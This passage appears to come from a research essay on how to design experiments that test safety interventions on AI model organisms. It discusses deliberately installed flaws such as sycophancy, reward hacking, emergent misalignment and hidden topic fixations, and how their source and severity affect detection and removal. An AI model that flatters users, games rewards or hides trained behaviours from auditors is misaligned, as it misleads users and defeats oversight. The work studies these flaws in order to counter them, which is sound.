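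Detection depended on how the training examples were written as well as on the training method, so two flaws that both come from demonstrations can differ in how hard they are to detect. For the submarine behavior, the researchers built a second set of models with the same methods and similar rates of the behavior, but with training examples that a language model had written from scratch. The behavior was generally harder for the tools to detect in these models than in those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets.

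The low score for the altered DPO stage also has two possible explanations. It may come from installing the behavior during the original preference training, or from dilution, since only about 1 in 42 pairs concerned cake. Diluting the later training with an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo 2, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. But nobody has tested whether later training diluted to the same 1 in 42 would be equally hard to detect.

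Because the researchers built each behavior at only one rate, they could not measure the effect of severity. The tools did better on the behaviors that appeared more often, but a fixation on submarines differs from a preference for Italian food in more than frequency. A study of interventions would need to build the flaw from each source at two or more severities.

### What each adjustment changes besides severity

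Laboratories can set the severity of an installed flaw in several ways, and none of them changes severity alone.

| Adjustment | What else it can change |
|---|---|
| Share of flawed examples in the data | Which situations trigger the flaw, and how much sound behavior the model learns |
| Amount of training | How far the flaw spreads beyond its topic, and how much general ability the model loses |
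| Choice of checkpoint | The same things as the amount of training, in a model that may still be changing quickly |
| Adapter strength | General ability, which returns toward the host model's |

Reducing the share of flawed data can hide a flaw instead of weakening it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. All the harmful recipes, and none of the harmless ones, were for fish. The harmless recipes suppressed misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the models still gave such answers when a prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. They did so more often when the harmful share was larger. A test without those cues would have made the flaw look mild. The flaw may be less hidden when flawed and sound examples cover the same topics, because the model then has no obvious cue to learn.

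Training for less time can make a flaw narrower. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models as they learned to write insecure code, with a checkpoint every 5 steps of a 40-step run. On average, 93% of the learning on this task came before the models showed misalignment on unrelated questions. Two checkpoints can therefore write insecure code almost equally often even though only the later one is broadly misaligned. If researchers lower one model's severity by stopping training early and another's by diluting its data, the flaws may differ in breadth for reasons unrelated to their source.

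Changing the training schedule may be safer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules on one narrow dataset. Among runs that had learned the data about equally well, they found no strong run with better alignment on other topics. For a given dataset, how far misalignment spreads to other topics may depend mainly on how well the model has learned the data.

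If researchers install the flaw with an adapter, a small set of added parameters, they can multiply the adapter's effect by a number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to the weight merging used earlier to vary overconfidence. Wang and colleagues did this with a model organism that recommends overly aggressive treatment for young patients. The model chose the biased answer on 72% of the test questions at full strength and on 74% to 76% at reduced strengths down to 0.8. The rate fell below the researchers' threshold only at 0.6 or less. As they reduced the strength, the model's accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the host's. Scaling down an adapter can therefore restore ability before it reduces the flaw, and severity does not fall in proportion to strength.

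Using the same adjustment for every source makes sense where possible. A laboratory can also build two models from one source and bring them to the same severity with different adjustments. If an intervention works equally well on both, the choice of adjustment probably matters little.

### Matches that hold on only one test

Models that match in severity on a short test may differ on a longer one. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on filtered and unfiltered data. An auditing model held conversations with them, and a judge rated how concerning their behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the models trained on filtered data scored 0.31 above the original model, and those trained on unfiltered data scored 0.26 above it. Filtering showed a benefit only when conversations could run to 30 turns. A laboratory using the shorter test would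 have considered the models matched. The paper suggests that short conversations rarely create enough sustained pressure to bring out the flaw, but does not test this.

A flaw can also appear where it should not. Szablewski and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 general prompts, and the models in their main analysis showed the behavior on at most 1% of them. They also asked a language model to guess the behavior from ordinary responses to unrelated requests. It guessed fairly well for OLMo 2 models that had learned about submarines from documents. The researchers excluded these models from the main results because their behavior was too conspicuous elsewhere, even though they mentioned submarines on 73% to 75% of military prompts, close to the 74% for the comparable model with an altered DPO stage.

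For sycophancy, a full match would also have to cover each type of pressure, as well as firmness and push. Matching all of these at once would require many more training runs and might be impossible for some sources. The practical choice is to match the behavior the intervention is supposed to reduce and measure the rest, so readers can see what remains unequal.

### Damage from installing a flaw

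Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave traces throughout a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms built on seven models. They compared each organism's internal activity with the original model's on the first few words of unrelated web text. When they added this difference to the organism's activity, the organism wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests. An investigator with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an investigator that could only chat with them, even with ten times as many questions.

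The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Since every training example concerns the same topic, the model can lower its training error by keeping that topic constantly active. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no detectable traces. An intervention might therefore work on a model organism by removing this constant signal, which may be absent when a flaw comes from broad training.

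Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data, which greatly reduced the traces. But in Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also weakened the false beliefs they were trying to install, so some of the reduction may have come from a milder flaw. This could help explain why Szablewski and colleagues, who held the rate constant, found no consistent effect of mixing on detection.

Narrow training can also damage abilities unrelated to the flaw. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, Arcadia Alignment found that most of the organisms it tested did well on a general knowledge test but followed instructions less reliably and expressed less consistent preferences than their original models. The team also examined the Qwen3 14B versions of the AuditBench models. Of 18,584 texts written by the versions trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional model or company from those documents. In a sample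 of these texts, 41% had no connection to the prompt.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new format, which probably explains why one of them often failed to reason properly. The main AuditBench results come from Llama. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or humorous will naturally follow instructions less precisely. The leaked training text is harder to dismiss, because many of the prompts did not call for it.

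Side effects can also come from simple mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of their models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. Almost all of these models had gone through KTO. The cause was an error in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's response. After the team corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected one fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Without this check, researchers comparing SFT with preference training could have attributed the behavior to preference training in general.

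Wang and colleagues propose three checks to catch such problems:

- The organism shows the behavior when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It keeps the host model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning and internal activity on unrelated prompts resemble the host's.

They applied these checks to organisms with three medical biases, all built on Llama 3.1 8B. Among organisms with an adequately installed bias, those trained by DPO kept more of the host's medical accuracy than those trained by SFT, by 10 to 17 percentage points of the host's level depending on the bias. SFT and DPO organisms matched for severity would therefore still differ in ability. Training another copy of the host with each method on sound examples would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the method itself.

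The same experiments give a reason not to mix in unrelated data by default. In all six comparisons, adding general chat data made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the host's. One chat dataset contained many formatted answers, and models trained with it used bulleted lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the host. The models trained without chat data had almost no readable traces for mixing to remove.

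### Flaws that are too expensive to build

Full pretraining is the hardest source to include because it takes a great deal of computing power, even for models as small as those of Tice and colleagues. Matching severity takes several times more, because a laboratory seldom reaches the target rate on the first attempt. It is more practical to build the pretrained flaw once and adjust the other sources to match it. The same order suits reinforcement learning, where reward hacking can increase quickly once it begins. Researchers can save frequent checkpoints, choose one with a moderate rate, and match the other sources to it.

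The closest substitute for full pretraining is to add flawed text near the end of base-model training. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late was almost as effective as adding them throughout, but their documents were meant to improve behavior. The result does not establish that a flaw installed late would respond to an intervention the same way as a flaw that built up throughout pretraining.

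Training a finished assistant on documents takes far less computing power but is a poorer substitute for pretraining. The documents look like pretraining text, but the model is trained on them last. Minder and colleagues compared some of their document-trained organisms with the original base models, so the difference in activity included the effects of all the post-training. The investigator still identified the topic of the documents about as well as before, so the narrow set of documents at the end had left a clearer mark than the much broader training before it.

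Another inexpensive option is distillation, in which a clean model is trained on the responses of a model that has the flaw. Szablewski and colleagues built 96 such students, each with a different architecture from its teacher's. At matched severity, the oracle's accuracy averaged 16% on students of trained teachers. It was 6% on students of DPO-trained teachers, lower than the 11% on models with an altered DPO stage. Distillation can therefore produce a flaw that is as hard to detect as one from realistic preference training. But the student acquired its flaw by imitation, so the two flaws may not be equally hard to remove.

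Researchers can also leave out a training stage and study the flaws that remain. In a discussion of *three types of model organism*, one participant suggests adding such models to the essay's classification, and the reply counts them as natural organisms. The flaws in these models have a more realistic origin than installed flaws, but researchers cannot choose their severity, so they would have to adjust an installed flaw to match.

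No matched comparison has yet included all the main sources. Szablewski and colleagues changed only the DPO stage of the original training, and they expect flaws to be harder to detect the earlier they are introduced, because later training would blend them with everything else the model learns.

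## Designing and analysing the comparison

Even well-matched model organisms can give a misleading result if a laboratory tests them in the wrong combinations. To separate the effect of a flaw's source from the effect of its severity, the laboratory has to test each source at several severities and compare the intervention with a control for each combination. Statisticians call this a factorial design.

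### Crossing source, severity and intervention

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an intervention works equally well on sycophancy from demonstrations (SFT) and sycophancy from preference training. It uses each method to train sycophancy into the same host model, adjusting the training to produce rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. This gives six kinds of organism. The laboratory then makes three copies of each. One receives the intervention, one receives the same amount of training on unrelated text, and one receives no further training.

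Copies of a model are identical until the laboratory trains them, so differences between them cannot come from how the flaw was installed. All the copies should answer the same test prompts. Yao and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same questions, with the same wording and order of options.

The comparison includes a copy with unrelated training because any further training may weaken a recently installed flaw. Africa and Mani included a similar control when they tested five methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers. Their control trained the model on its most probable answers, without any selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 percentage points on average, more than under three of the five methods, although the control covered one fewer model. Without this control, the small reductions from those three methods might have looked like a benefit of selecting answers.

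### An intervention that works equally well on every flaw

Suppose the intervention lowers the log-odds of a sycophantic response by 1.5, whatever the source or severity of the flaw, and that unrelated training has no effect.

| Starting rate | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Final rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 67% | 23 points |
| 50% | 0 | −1.5 | 18% | 32 points |
| 10% | −2.2 | −3.7 | 2% | 8 points |

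If the laboratory skipped the factorial design and tested only a preference-trained flaw at 50% and a demonstration-trained flaw at 10%, the rates would fall by 32 and 8 points. Although the source makes no difference, the intervention would seem to work four times as well on sycophancy from preference training.

Medical statisticians face the same compression of rates near 0% and 100%. The example analysis in *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects for Use in Cost-Effectiveness Models* already used log-odds, and adding the patients' starting risk did not improve the fit.

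The choice of scale does not explain every unequal result, however. In the earlier example, Model A's sycophancy rate fell from 20% to 4%, a drop of 1.8 in log-odds. The same drop in log-odds would have taken Model B from 60% to 20%, but its rate fell only to 56%.

### An intervention that depends on the source

Suppose instead that the intervention lowers the log-odds by 1.5 for flaws from demonstrations but by only 0.5 for flaws from preference training.

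| Starting rate | Final rate, demonstrations | Final rate, preference training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 85% | 18 points |
| 50% | 18% | 38% | 20 points |
| 10% | 2% | 6% | 4 points |

In the incomplete test, the intervention would again seem to work better on the preference-trained flaw, which falls by 12 points from 50%, than on the demonstration-trained flaw, which falls by 8 points from 10%. The factorial design shows that the intervention works better on the demonstration-trained flaw. Each row compares flaws that started at the same rate, and the demonstration-trained flaw ends lower in all three.

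Matching the starting rates also removes most of the disagreement about which scale to use. If two flaws start at the same rate, the one that ends lower has fallen further in both percentage points and log-odds.

But flaws with the same average rate can be distributed differently across prompts. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of flattering the user on every prompt, while another has a 99% chance on half of the prompts and a 1% chance on the rest. Lowering the log-odds by 1.5 on every prompt reduces the first model's average rate from 50% to 18%, but the second's only to 48%. Huang and Zhang found that real models also answer some prompts consistently and others inconsistently. The laboratory should therefore estimate the log-odds for each prompt and average the changes across prompts.

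### The regression and its coefficients

A regression combines all the comparisons in one equation. Let y be the average log-odds of a sycophantic response in a copy after its further training. Let P be 1 for preference training and 0 for demonstrations, and let T be 1 for the intervention and 0 for unrelated training. L is the severity that the laboratory aimed for, in log-odds, so it is −2.2, 0 or 2.2. Then:

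y = β₀ + β₁P + β₂L + β₃PL + T(β₄ + β₅P + β₆L + β₇PL)

The terms outside the brackets describe the copies with unrelated training. If the flaws were well matched and unrelated training has no effect, β₂ will be close to 1 and β₀, β₁ and β₃ close to 0. The terms inside the brackets describe the effect of the intervention.

| Coefficient | Question | Value if source does not matter | Value if source matters |
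|---|---|---|---|
| β₄ | How much does the intervention change a demonstration-trained flaw that starts at 50%? | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| β₅ | How much does the effect differ for a preference-trained flaw that also starts at 50%? | 0 | +1.0 |
| β₆ | How much does the effect on a demonstration-trained flaw change with each extra unit of severity? | 0 | 0 |
| β₇ | How much does the difference between the sources change with each extra unit of severity? | 0 | 0 |

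The last two columns give the values for the two examples above. The laboratory should name β₅ as the main test of source before it sees the results, because an equation with eight coefficients offers many chances of a false positive. If β₇ is not zero, β₅ describes the difference between the sources only at a starting rate of 50%.

The laboratory can estimate the same four coefficients more simply. For each organism, it subtracts the log-odds of the copy with unrelated training from those of the copy with the intervention. It can then regress the resulting effects, one per organism, on P, L and PL. Comparing unrelated training with no further training in the same way shows what further training does by itself.

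### Interaction on two scales

When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians say that the two factors interact. Whether they interact can depend on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate this with data on lung cancer:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

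If the two effects added up, smokers exposed to asbestos would have a risk of about 1.5%. Their actual risk is three percentage points higher, so the interaction is positive on the risk scale. But smoking alone multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.7 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If these effects multiplied, the two together would raise the odds about 53-fold. The actual increase is about 43-fold, so the interaction is negative on the odds scale.

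VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, since they serve different purposes. The difference in percentage points shows where a limited treatment would do the most good. In this case, removing asbestos from smokers' homes would save more lives than removing it from non-smokers' homes.

The intervention that lowers the log-odds by 1.5 everywhere also gives different results on different scales. Its effect in log-odds does not depend on severity, but it prevents 32 sycophantic responses per 100 in a model that starts at 50% and only 8 in a model that starts at 10%. A developer with time to treat only one of two equally used models should choose the one that starts at 50%. A report that severe flaws respond better should therefore include the scale used.

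### Total effects and effects at a fixed severity

The source of a flaw also affects its severity. Suppose that a typical round of training on demonstrations produces a sycophancy rate of 10%, and a typical round of preference training produces 50%. After an intervention that works equally well regardless of source, the two models end at 2% and 18%, so the total effect of source on the final rate is 16 percentage points. If the laboratory instead brings both flaws to 50% before the intervention, both models end at 18%, and the effect of source at that fixed severity is zero.

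A developer needs the total effect to know how much sycophancy will remain after ordinary training and the intervention. Researchers need the effect at a fixed severity to know whether a result on a model organism applies to a natural flaw of equal severity. When source and severity interact, nobody can divide the total effect into fixed shares for each, for the same reason that nobody can assign fixed shares of a flaw to training stages.

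Holding severity fixed assumes that the laboratory can set it without changing anything else that affects the intervention. This is never quite true, because some training methods need many more examples than others to produce a flaw at the same rate. If the extra training makes the flaw harder to remove, the measured effect of source will include that difficulty. This may be acceptable if the source always needs that much training, but the laboratory should report how many examples each method used.

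Adjusting for severity afterward, in models the laboratory did not build, requires a stronger assumption. Suppose that preference training makes models more sycophantic and that knowledge makes them less so. A preference-trained model with a sycophancy rate of only 10% is then likely to be unusually knowledgeable, while a demonstration-trained model with the same rate may be ordinary. If knowledge also helps the intervention work, then comparing the two models at equal severity would make an effect of knowledge look like an effect of preference training. This can happen even if knowledge and source are unrelated across all models. Installing both flaws in the same host model avoids the problem.

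VanderWeele and Knol similarly note that researchers who control only the treatment can find out which groups respond better to it. To learn how a member of one group would have responded in the other, they also need group membership to be free of confounding. A laboratory that applies an intervention to released models can therefore find that those with preference-trained flaws respond less, but this doesn't show that the same models would have responded better if they had learned the flaw from demonstrations.

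### Starting rates that are too high by chance

A model that scores unusually high on one test will usually score lower on the next, because part of its high score was luck. This is regression to the mean, and it can look like the effect of an intervention.

Matching organisms on their measured scores can also create a false effect of source. Suppose a laboratory trains many organisms from each source. Their true rates of the flaw average 40% for demonstrations and 50% for preference training, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each source. The laboratory tests every organism on 100 prompts, which adds a random error of about 5 points, and keeps those that score 50%. Because the true rates and the errors vary by about the same amount, about half of an organism's distance from its group's average is measurement error. The selected organisms will therefore have an average true rate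 of about 45% if they were trained on demonstrations and 50% if they came from preference training. On a second test without any intervention, the first group's average score will fall by about 5 points and the second group's will not change.

As in matching, the remedy is to retest on new prompts and count only the second score as the starting rate. The untreated copies provide a further check, since any fall in their scores must come from remeasurement. The same care is needed when researchers discard organisms in which the flaw did not take hold, as Africa and Mani did, because any cutoff on a noisy score removes some organisms that scored low by chance and keeps some that scored high by chance.

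Even without selection, the starting rate and the fall are correlated, because the fall is the starting rate minus the final rate. A random error that raises the measured starting rate by 3 points raises the measured fall by the same amount. With the standard deviations above, an intervention that did nothing would still produce a correlation of 0.5 between the two. A model that scored 10 points higher at the start would seem to fall by 5 points more, as if the intervention worked better on severe flaws.

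Sharp, Thompson and Altman (1996), in *The relation between treatment benefit and underlying risk in meta-analysis*, warned medical researchers about this problem. Researchers who combined trials often compared each trial's benefit with the rate of illness in its control group, although the benefit is calculated from that rate. *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* adds that the control group's rate is only a substitute for the patients' underlying risk, which is hard to measure.

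Sharp and colleagues preferred to relate the benefit to patient characteristics measured at the start. In a factorial design, the equivalent is the severity the laboratory aimed for. L in the regression is this target rather than the measured rate because chance variation in the test results can't change a target set beforehand. A laboratory that has only measured rates can divide its prompts in two, using one half to classify each model's severity and the other to calculate the fall in its rate. This removes the built-in correlation, but errors in the first half will still make the effect of severity look weaker than it is.

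### Why the trained model is the unit of replication

Testing one model organism from each source on 10,000 prompts would measure precisely how those two organisms respond to the intervention, but it would not show how responses differ between the sources in general.

*Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard problems, shows that scores can vary much more between training runs than between tests of the same model. Sampling new answers from the same trained model typically gave a standard error of 0.6 percentage points on large tests. Repeating the training with three seeds gave scores of 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on one mathematics test.

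A result can be statistically significant across test questions but disappear when researchers repeat the training. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model trained once on each of four amounts of data seemed to improve steadily with more data, and one of the improvements was statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the model on each amount with three new seeds, and the four averages were almost identical.

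Treating every run as independent can also exaggerate the evidence. Africa and Mani report that only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy, and calculate that the probability of this happening by chance is below one in ten billion. But the runs apply seven methods to about 27 combinations of model and seed. If one organism is prone to become more sycophantic, it may do so under several methods, so the 174 runs are not independent. The direction of the result may well be right, but the calculated probability is too small.

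Let τ be the standard deviation of the intervention's true effect among organisms from one source, and let s²/n be the error variance from testing each organism on n prompts. With m organisms, the standard error of the average effect is:

√((τ² + s²/n) / m)

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. If τ is 0.5 and the flaws start at 50%, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 10,000 reduces the standard error by only about 4%, while doubling the number of organisms reduces it by 29%. Mild flaws, however, need more prompts. If the rate falls from 10% to about 2%, only about 12 of 500 responses are still sycophantic, and measuring this change in log-odds as precisely as a fall from 50% to 18% takes about five times as many prompts.

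Making a new organism means installing the flaw again with a new seed. Repeating only the intervention on the same organism measures variation in the intervention, but not in the flaws.

### How many organisms a test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured effect among organisms, and δ the difference between sources that the laboratory wants to detect. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of organisms per source is about:

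m = 21σ² / δ²

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same kind of calculation for a model trained to reason in Greek. The model's accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds for each version of the training, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. This variation was larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. The amount of variation depended on the measure, since accuracy differed between seeds but all three reasoned entirely in Greek.

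The table applies the formula to the effect of an intervention, in log-odds.

| Standard deviation among organisms | Organisms per source to detect a difference of 1.0 | Organisms per source to detect a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 21 | 84 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because a laboratory cannot estimate the standard deviation from two organisms. With a modest difference of 0.5, a flaw that starts at 50% falls to 27% for one source and 18% for the other.

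Few studies report the standard deviation that this calculation needs. In the experiments by Africa and Mani, the change in sycophancy under each of five methods had a standard deviation of 12 to 17 points, or about 0.5 to 0.7 in log-odds near the middle of the scale. This variation includes differences between five host models, so organisms built on one host may vary less. The 4.4 points in the Greek experiment correspond to about 0.2 in log-odds, but they describe accuracy, not the response to an intervention. A standard deviation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for planning, and a pilot with a few organisms from each source could replace it with a measured estimate.

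With that guess, detecting a difference of 0.5 between the sources requires 21 organisms per source, or seven at each of the three severities. This assumes that the difference is the same at every severity. Testing whether the difference changes by 0.5 between starting rates of 10% and 90% would take about six times as many organisms.

VanderWeele and Knol warn that interactions generally need larger samples than overall effects. That applies here because every organism contributes to the estimate of the intervention's average effect, whereas the effect of source is estimated by comparing two halves of the sample. Detecting a difference between sources as large as the average effect takes four times as many organisms as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

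The computing time is manageable for flaws installed by fine-tuning. Africa and Mani needed about 20 minutes on two processors to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, installing the flaw in 42 organisms and then training two copies of each would take about 42 hours. Preference training, trial runs and testing would add to this.

### A cheaper design

Using fewer severities saves the trial runs needed to reach each target, but it does not reduce the number of organisms needed to estimate the effect of source, which depends on the total for each source. A laboratory that can reach only one severity should therefore bring all its organisms, from both sources, to about 50%. It will learn whether source matters at that severity, but not what effect severity has.

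If producing the flaw from one source takes far more resources than from the other, the laboratory can produce it at one severity from the first source and at several from the second. For example, if a model became sycophantic during pretraining, with a rate of 60%, the laboratory could train other models on demonstrations to be sycophantic at rates of 30%, 60% and 85%. The models at 60% provide the matched comparison, and the other two groups show how the effect changes with severity. This is enough to separate the effect of severity from that of source, as long as severity changes the effect in the same way for both sources. The laboratory can't test that assumption without a second severity from the first source.

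The small number of pretrained models still limits the conclusion. Suppose the laboratory has eight cheap organisms at 60%, and their responses to the intervention have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. A single pretrained model would have to differ from their average by about 1.25 before chance became an unlikely explanation, which is more than the difference of 1.0 in the example where source mattered. With three pretrained models, the required difference falls to about 0.8, assuming that they vary as much as the cheap organisms do.

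Pretraining one model and repeating only its later training with three seeds would show how much the later training varies, but all three results would share whatever was peculiar to that pretraining run.

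## What tests of interventions have found so far

Experiments have shown that the same intervention can nearly remove one flaw and worsen another, and that facts a model learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts it learned in pretraining. Neither finding shows whether a flaw's source or its severity determines how it responds to an intervention, because the experiments rarely varied one while holding the other fixed.

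### Seven kinds of consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly when the prompt or the method of sampling changes, without anyone labeling the right answers. Africa and Mani tested seven versions on models they had fine-tuned to have one of four flaws. Two are the sycophancy about greatest common divisors and the reward hacking described earlier. The third is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful answers on other subjects. The fourth is a spurious correlation, in which a model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

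Five of the methods train the model on examples it writes itself. The other two, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT), use pairs of prompts that differ only in a misleading cue. The table shows the average change in each flaw, in percentage points, for host models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Method | What the model learns to reproduce | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
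|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | The answer a ranking model prefers, out of three generated in different ways | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that stay the same in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | Its own revised draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
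| Self-rewarding | Its own answer, with a score it gave itself | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Its answer to the prompt without the cue | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Its internal activity on the prompt without the cue | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| *Average starting rate* | | *76.1%* | *18.0%* | *40.3%* | *77.6%* |

Every method reduced reward hacking on average, and every method except diverse decoding increased sycophancy. The difference was largest for ACT, which reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but sycophancy in only 2 of 20. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in their text, but their tables add up to 682, apparently because they counted the 160 BCT and ACT runs as 80.

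BCT and ACT may have worked partly by damaging the models. After these two methods, the models averaged 26% and 28% on the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After the other five methods, they averaged 52% to 53%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by host puts the average for those five methods at about 33%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to carry out a hack. The damage could also distort the sycophancy scores, because the judge had to classify every response as either agreeing with the user's wrong answer or correcting it, even if the response did neither.

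### Brittle and coherent behavior

Africa and Mani explain the contrast by how stable each flaw is. They call the cheating brittle because their reward-hacking models cheat in many different ways, and a small change in the prompt or sampling changes the behavior. Training for consistency therefore suppresses it. Sycophancy is coherent in their terms because agreeing with the user is a single strategy that works on every prompt, so the same training reinforces it.

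The evidence for this explanation is a comparison of the training examples that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for the same prompts. The two models' outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but disagreement between two models does not establish instability within either one. The tasks also differ, since there are many ways to write a function and few ways to state a greatest common divisor. Honest answers to the same prompts might show a similar gap, so comparing them would show how much of the original gap comes from the flaws.

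Africa and Mani also worked out when choosing among a model's own answers should amplify a flaw. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is flawed. If a method samples k answers and keeps the one with the highest score, then:

probability that the kept answer is flawed = average of η(highest of k scores)

Selection therefore amplifies the flaw if η rises as the score rises, reduces it if η falls, and has no effect if η stays the same. In most of the experiments, η varied by less than ten percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, three methods reduced reward hacking about as much with one answer as with several, even though using one answer involves no selection. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was a general difference between the new training examples and the model's usual output.

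For sycophancy, however, Africa and Mani infer that selecting or revising answers causes the increase. Four of the five self-labeling methods raised sycophancy by 4 to 8 points, while it changed by only −0.7 points in the control described earlier, which involves no selection. But η was nearly flat for sycophancy too, so by their theorem selection should have had little effect. Randomness in sampling might account for part of the difference, since the control always took the most probable answer and most of the other methods did not.

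Results from two larger hosts, with 70 billion parameters each, are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward hacking is inherently brittle. None of the ten runs with self-labeling methods reduced it, and on average it rose by 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently. If so, brittleness depends on both the flaw and the model, and a laboratory would have to measure it before predicting what an intervention will do. Size is not the only possible explanation, because the ten runs used only one reward-hacking organism per host, and the researchers had installed the flaw with a lower learning rate and more passes through the data than in the smaller models.

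None of this is evidence about source, because all four flaws came from fine-tuning. The training datasets also differed in size, with about 20 examples for sycophancy, about 1,000 for reward hacking, and 3,000 in the financial dataset. In the sycophancy dataset, users gave correct answers and the model learned to confirm them. These examples contained no sycophancy, but the model went on to confirm wrong answers too.

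### Whether the effects follow starting severity

Sycophancy and reward hacking started at almost the same average rate, but sycophancy rose while reward hacking fell, so their starting rates cannot explain the difference. Emergent misalignment started much lower and also fell.

Starting rates affect how large the changes look. Under ACT, reward hacking fell by 55 percentage points and sycophancy rose by 19, but the changes are closer in size in log-odds, at about 2.5 and 2.0. They look so unequal in percentage points mainly because sycophancy had only 22 points left to rise. These conversions are approximate because the starting averages cover more organisms than the ACT runs do.

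The published figures don't show whether severity matters within a single flaw. Starting rates of sycophancy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, but the paper doesn't break down the changes by starting rate. For reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives a starting rate of about 76% in one place and 22.78% in another. The lower figure can't be right for every experiment it is given for, because in one of them the rate fell by 39 points.

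The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the host model. Averaged over the five self-labeling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in organisms built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 in those built on the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF protects a model from having its sycophancy amplified. However, the two hosts differ in SFT as well as preference training, and both learned the flaw from the same data, so the comparison does not test the effect of the flaw's source.

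A difference in starting severity could produce the same result. The base organisms' rate rose by 20 points, so it must have started at about 80% or lower on average. If the instruction-tuned organisms started at 98%, a shift in log-odds that takes a rate from 60% to 80% would have raised theirs only to 99%. Africa and Mani do not report starting rates for each host, so this explanation remains possible.

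### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Irpan and colleagues (2025), who developed ACT, found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that their results differed from Irpan's because Irpan's models were ordinary assistants. Such models are usually not sycophantic when the prompt contains no misleading cue, so training them to ignore the cue reinforces their good behavior. Africa and Mani argue that their own model organisms were already so sycophantic that the responses used as targets were often sycophantic too.

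Perfect consistency training would make a model's rate of the flaw on prompts with the cue match its rate on prompts without it. For example, an ordinary assistant that showed the flaw on 40% of prompts with the cue and 5% without it would improve by 35 points, while a model organism with rates of 70% and 90% would get worse by 20. On this account, the effect depends on the flaw's breadth, meaning whether it extends to prompts without the cue, so the rate on prompts with the cue is not enough to predict it.

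The explanation is plausible but fits the published example poorly. In that example, the prompt without the cue only asks the model for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It contains no claim to agree with, so a sycophantic response is hard to imagine unless the model confirms an answer that nobody gave. Reporting c for each organism would help test the explanation.

The source of the sycophancy could also explain the difference in results. Irpan's assistants became sycophantic in ordinary training, whereas Africa and Mani's organisms learned sycophancy from about 20 examples. The two studies therefore differed in both severity and source, as Models A and B did. Testing ACT on a fine-tuned organism with a low c would separate the two factors. If Africa and Mani are right, ACT should reduce that organism's sycophancy too.

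### Removing facts that came from different sources

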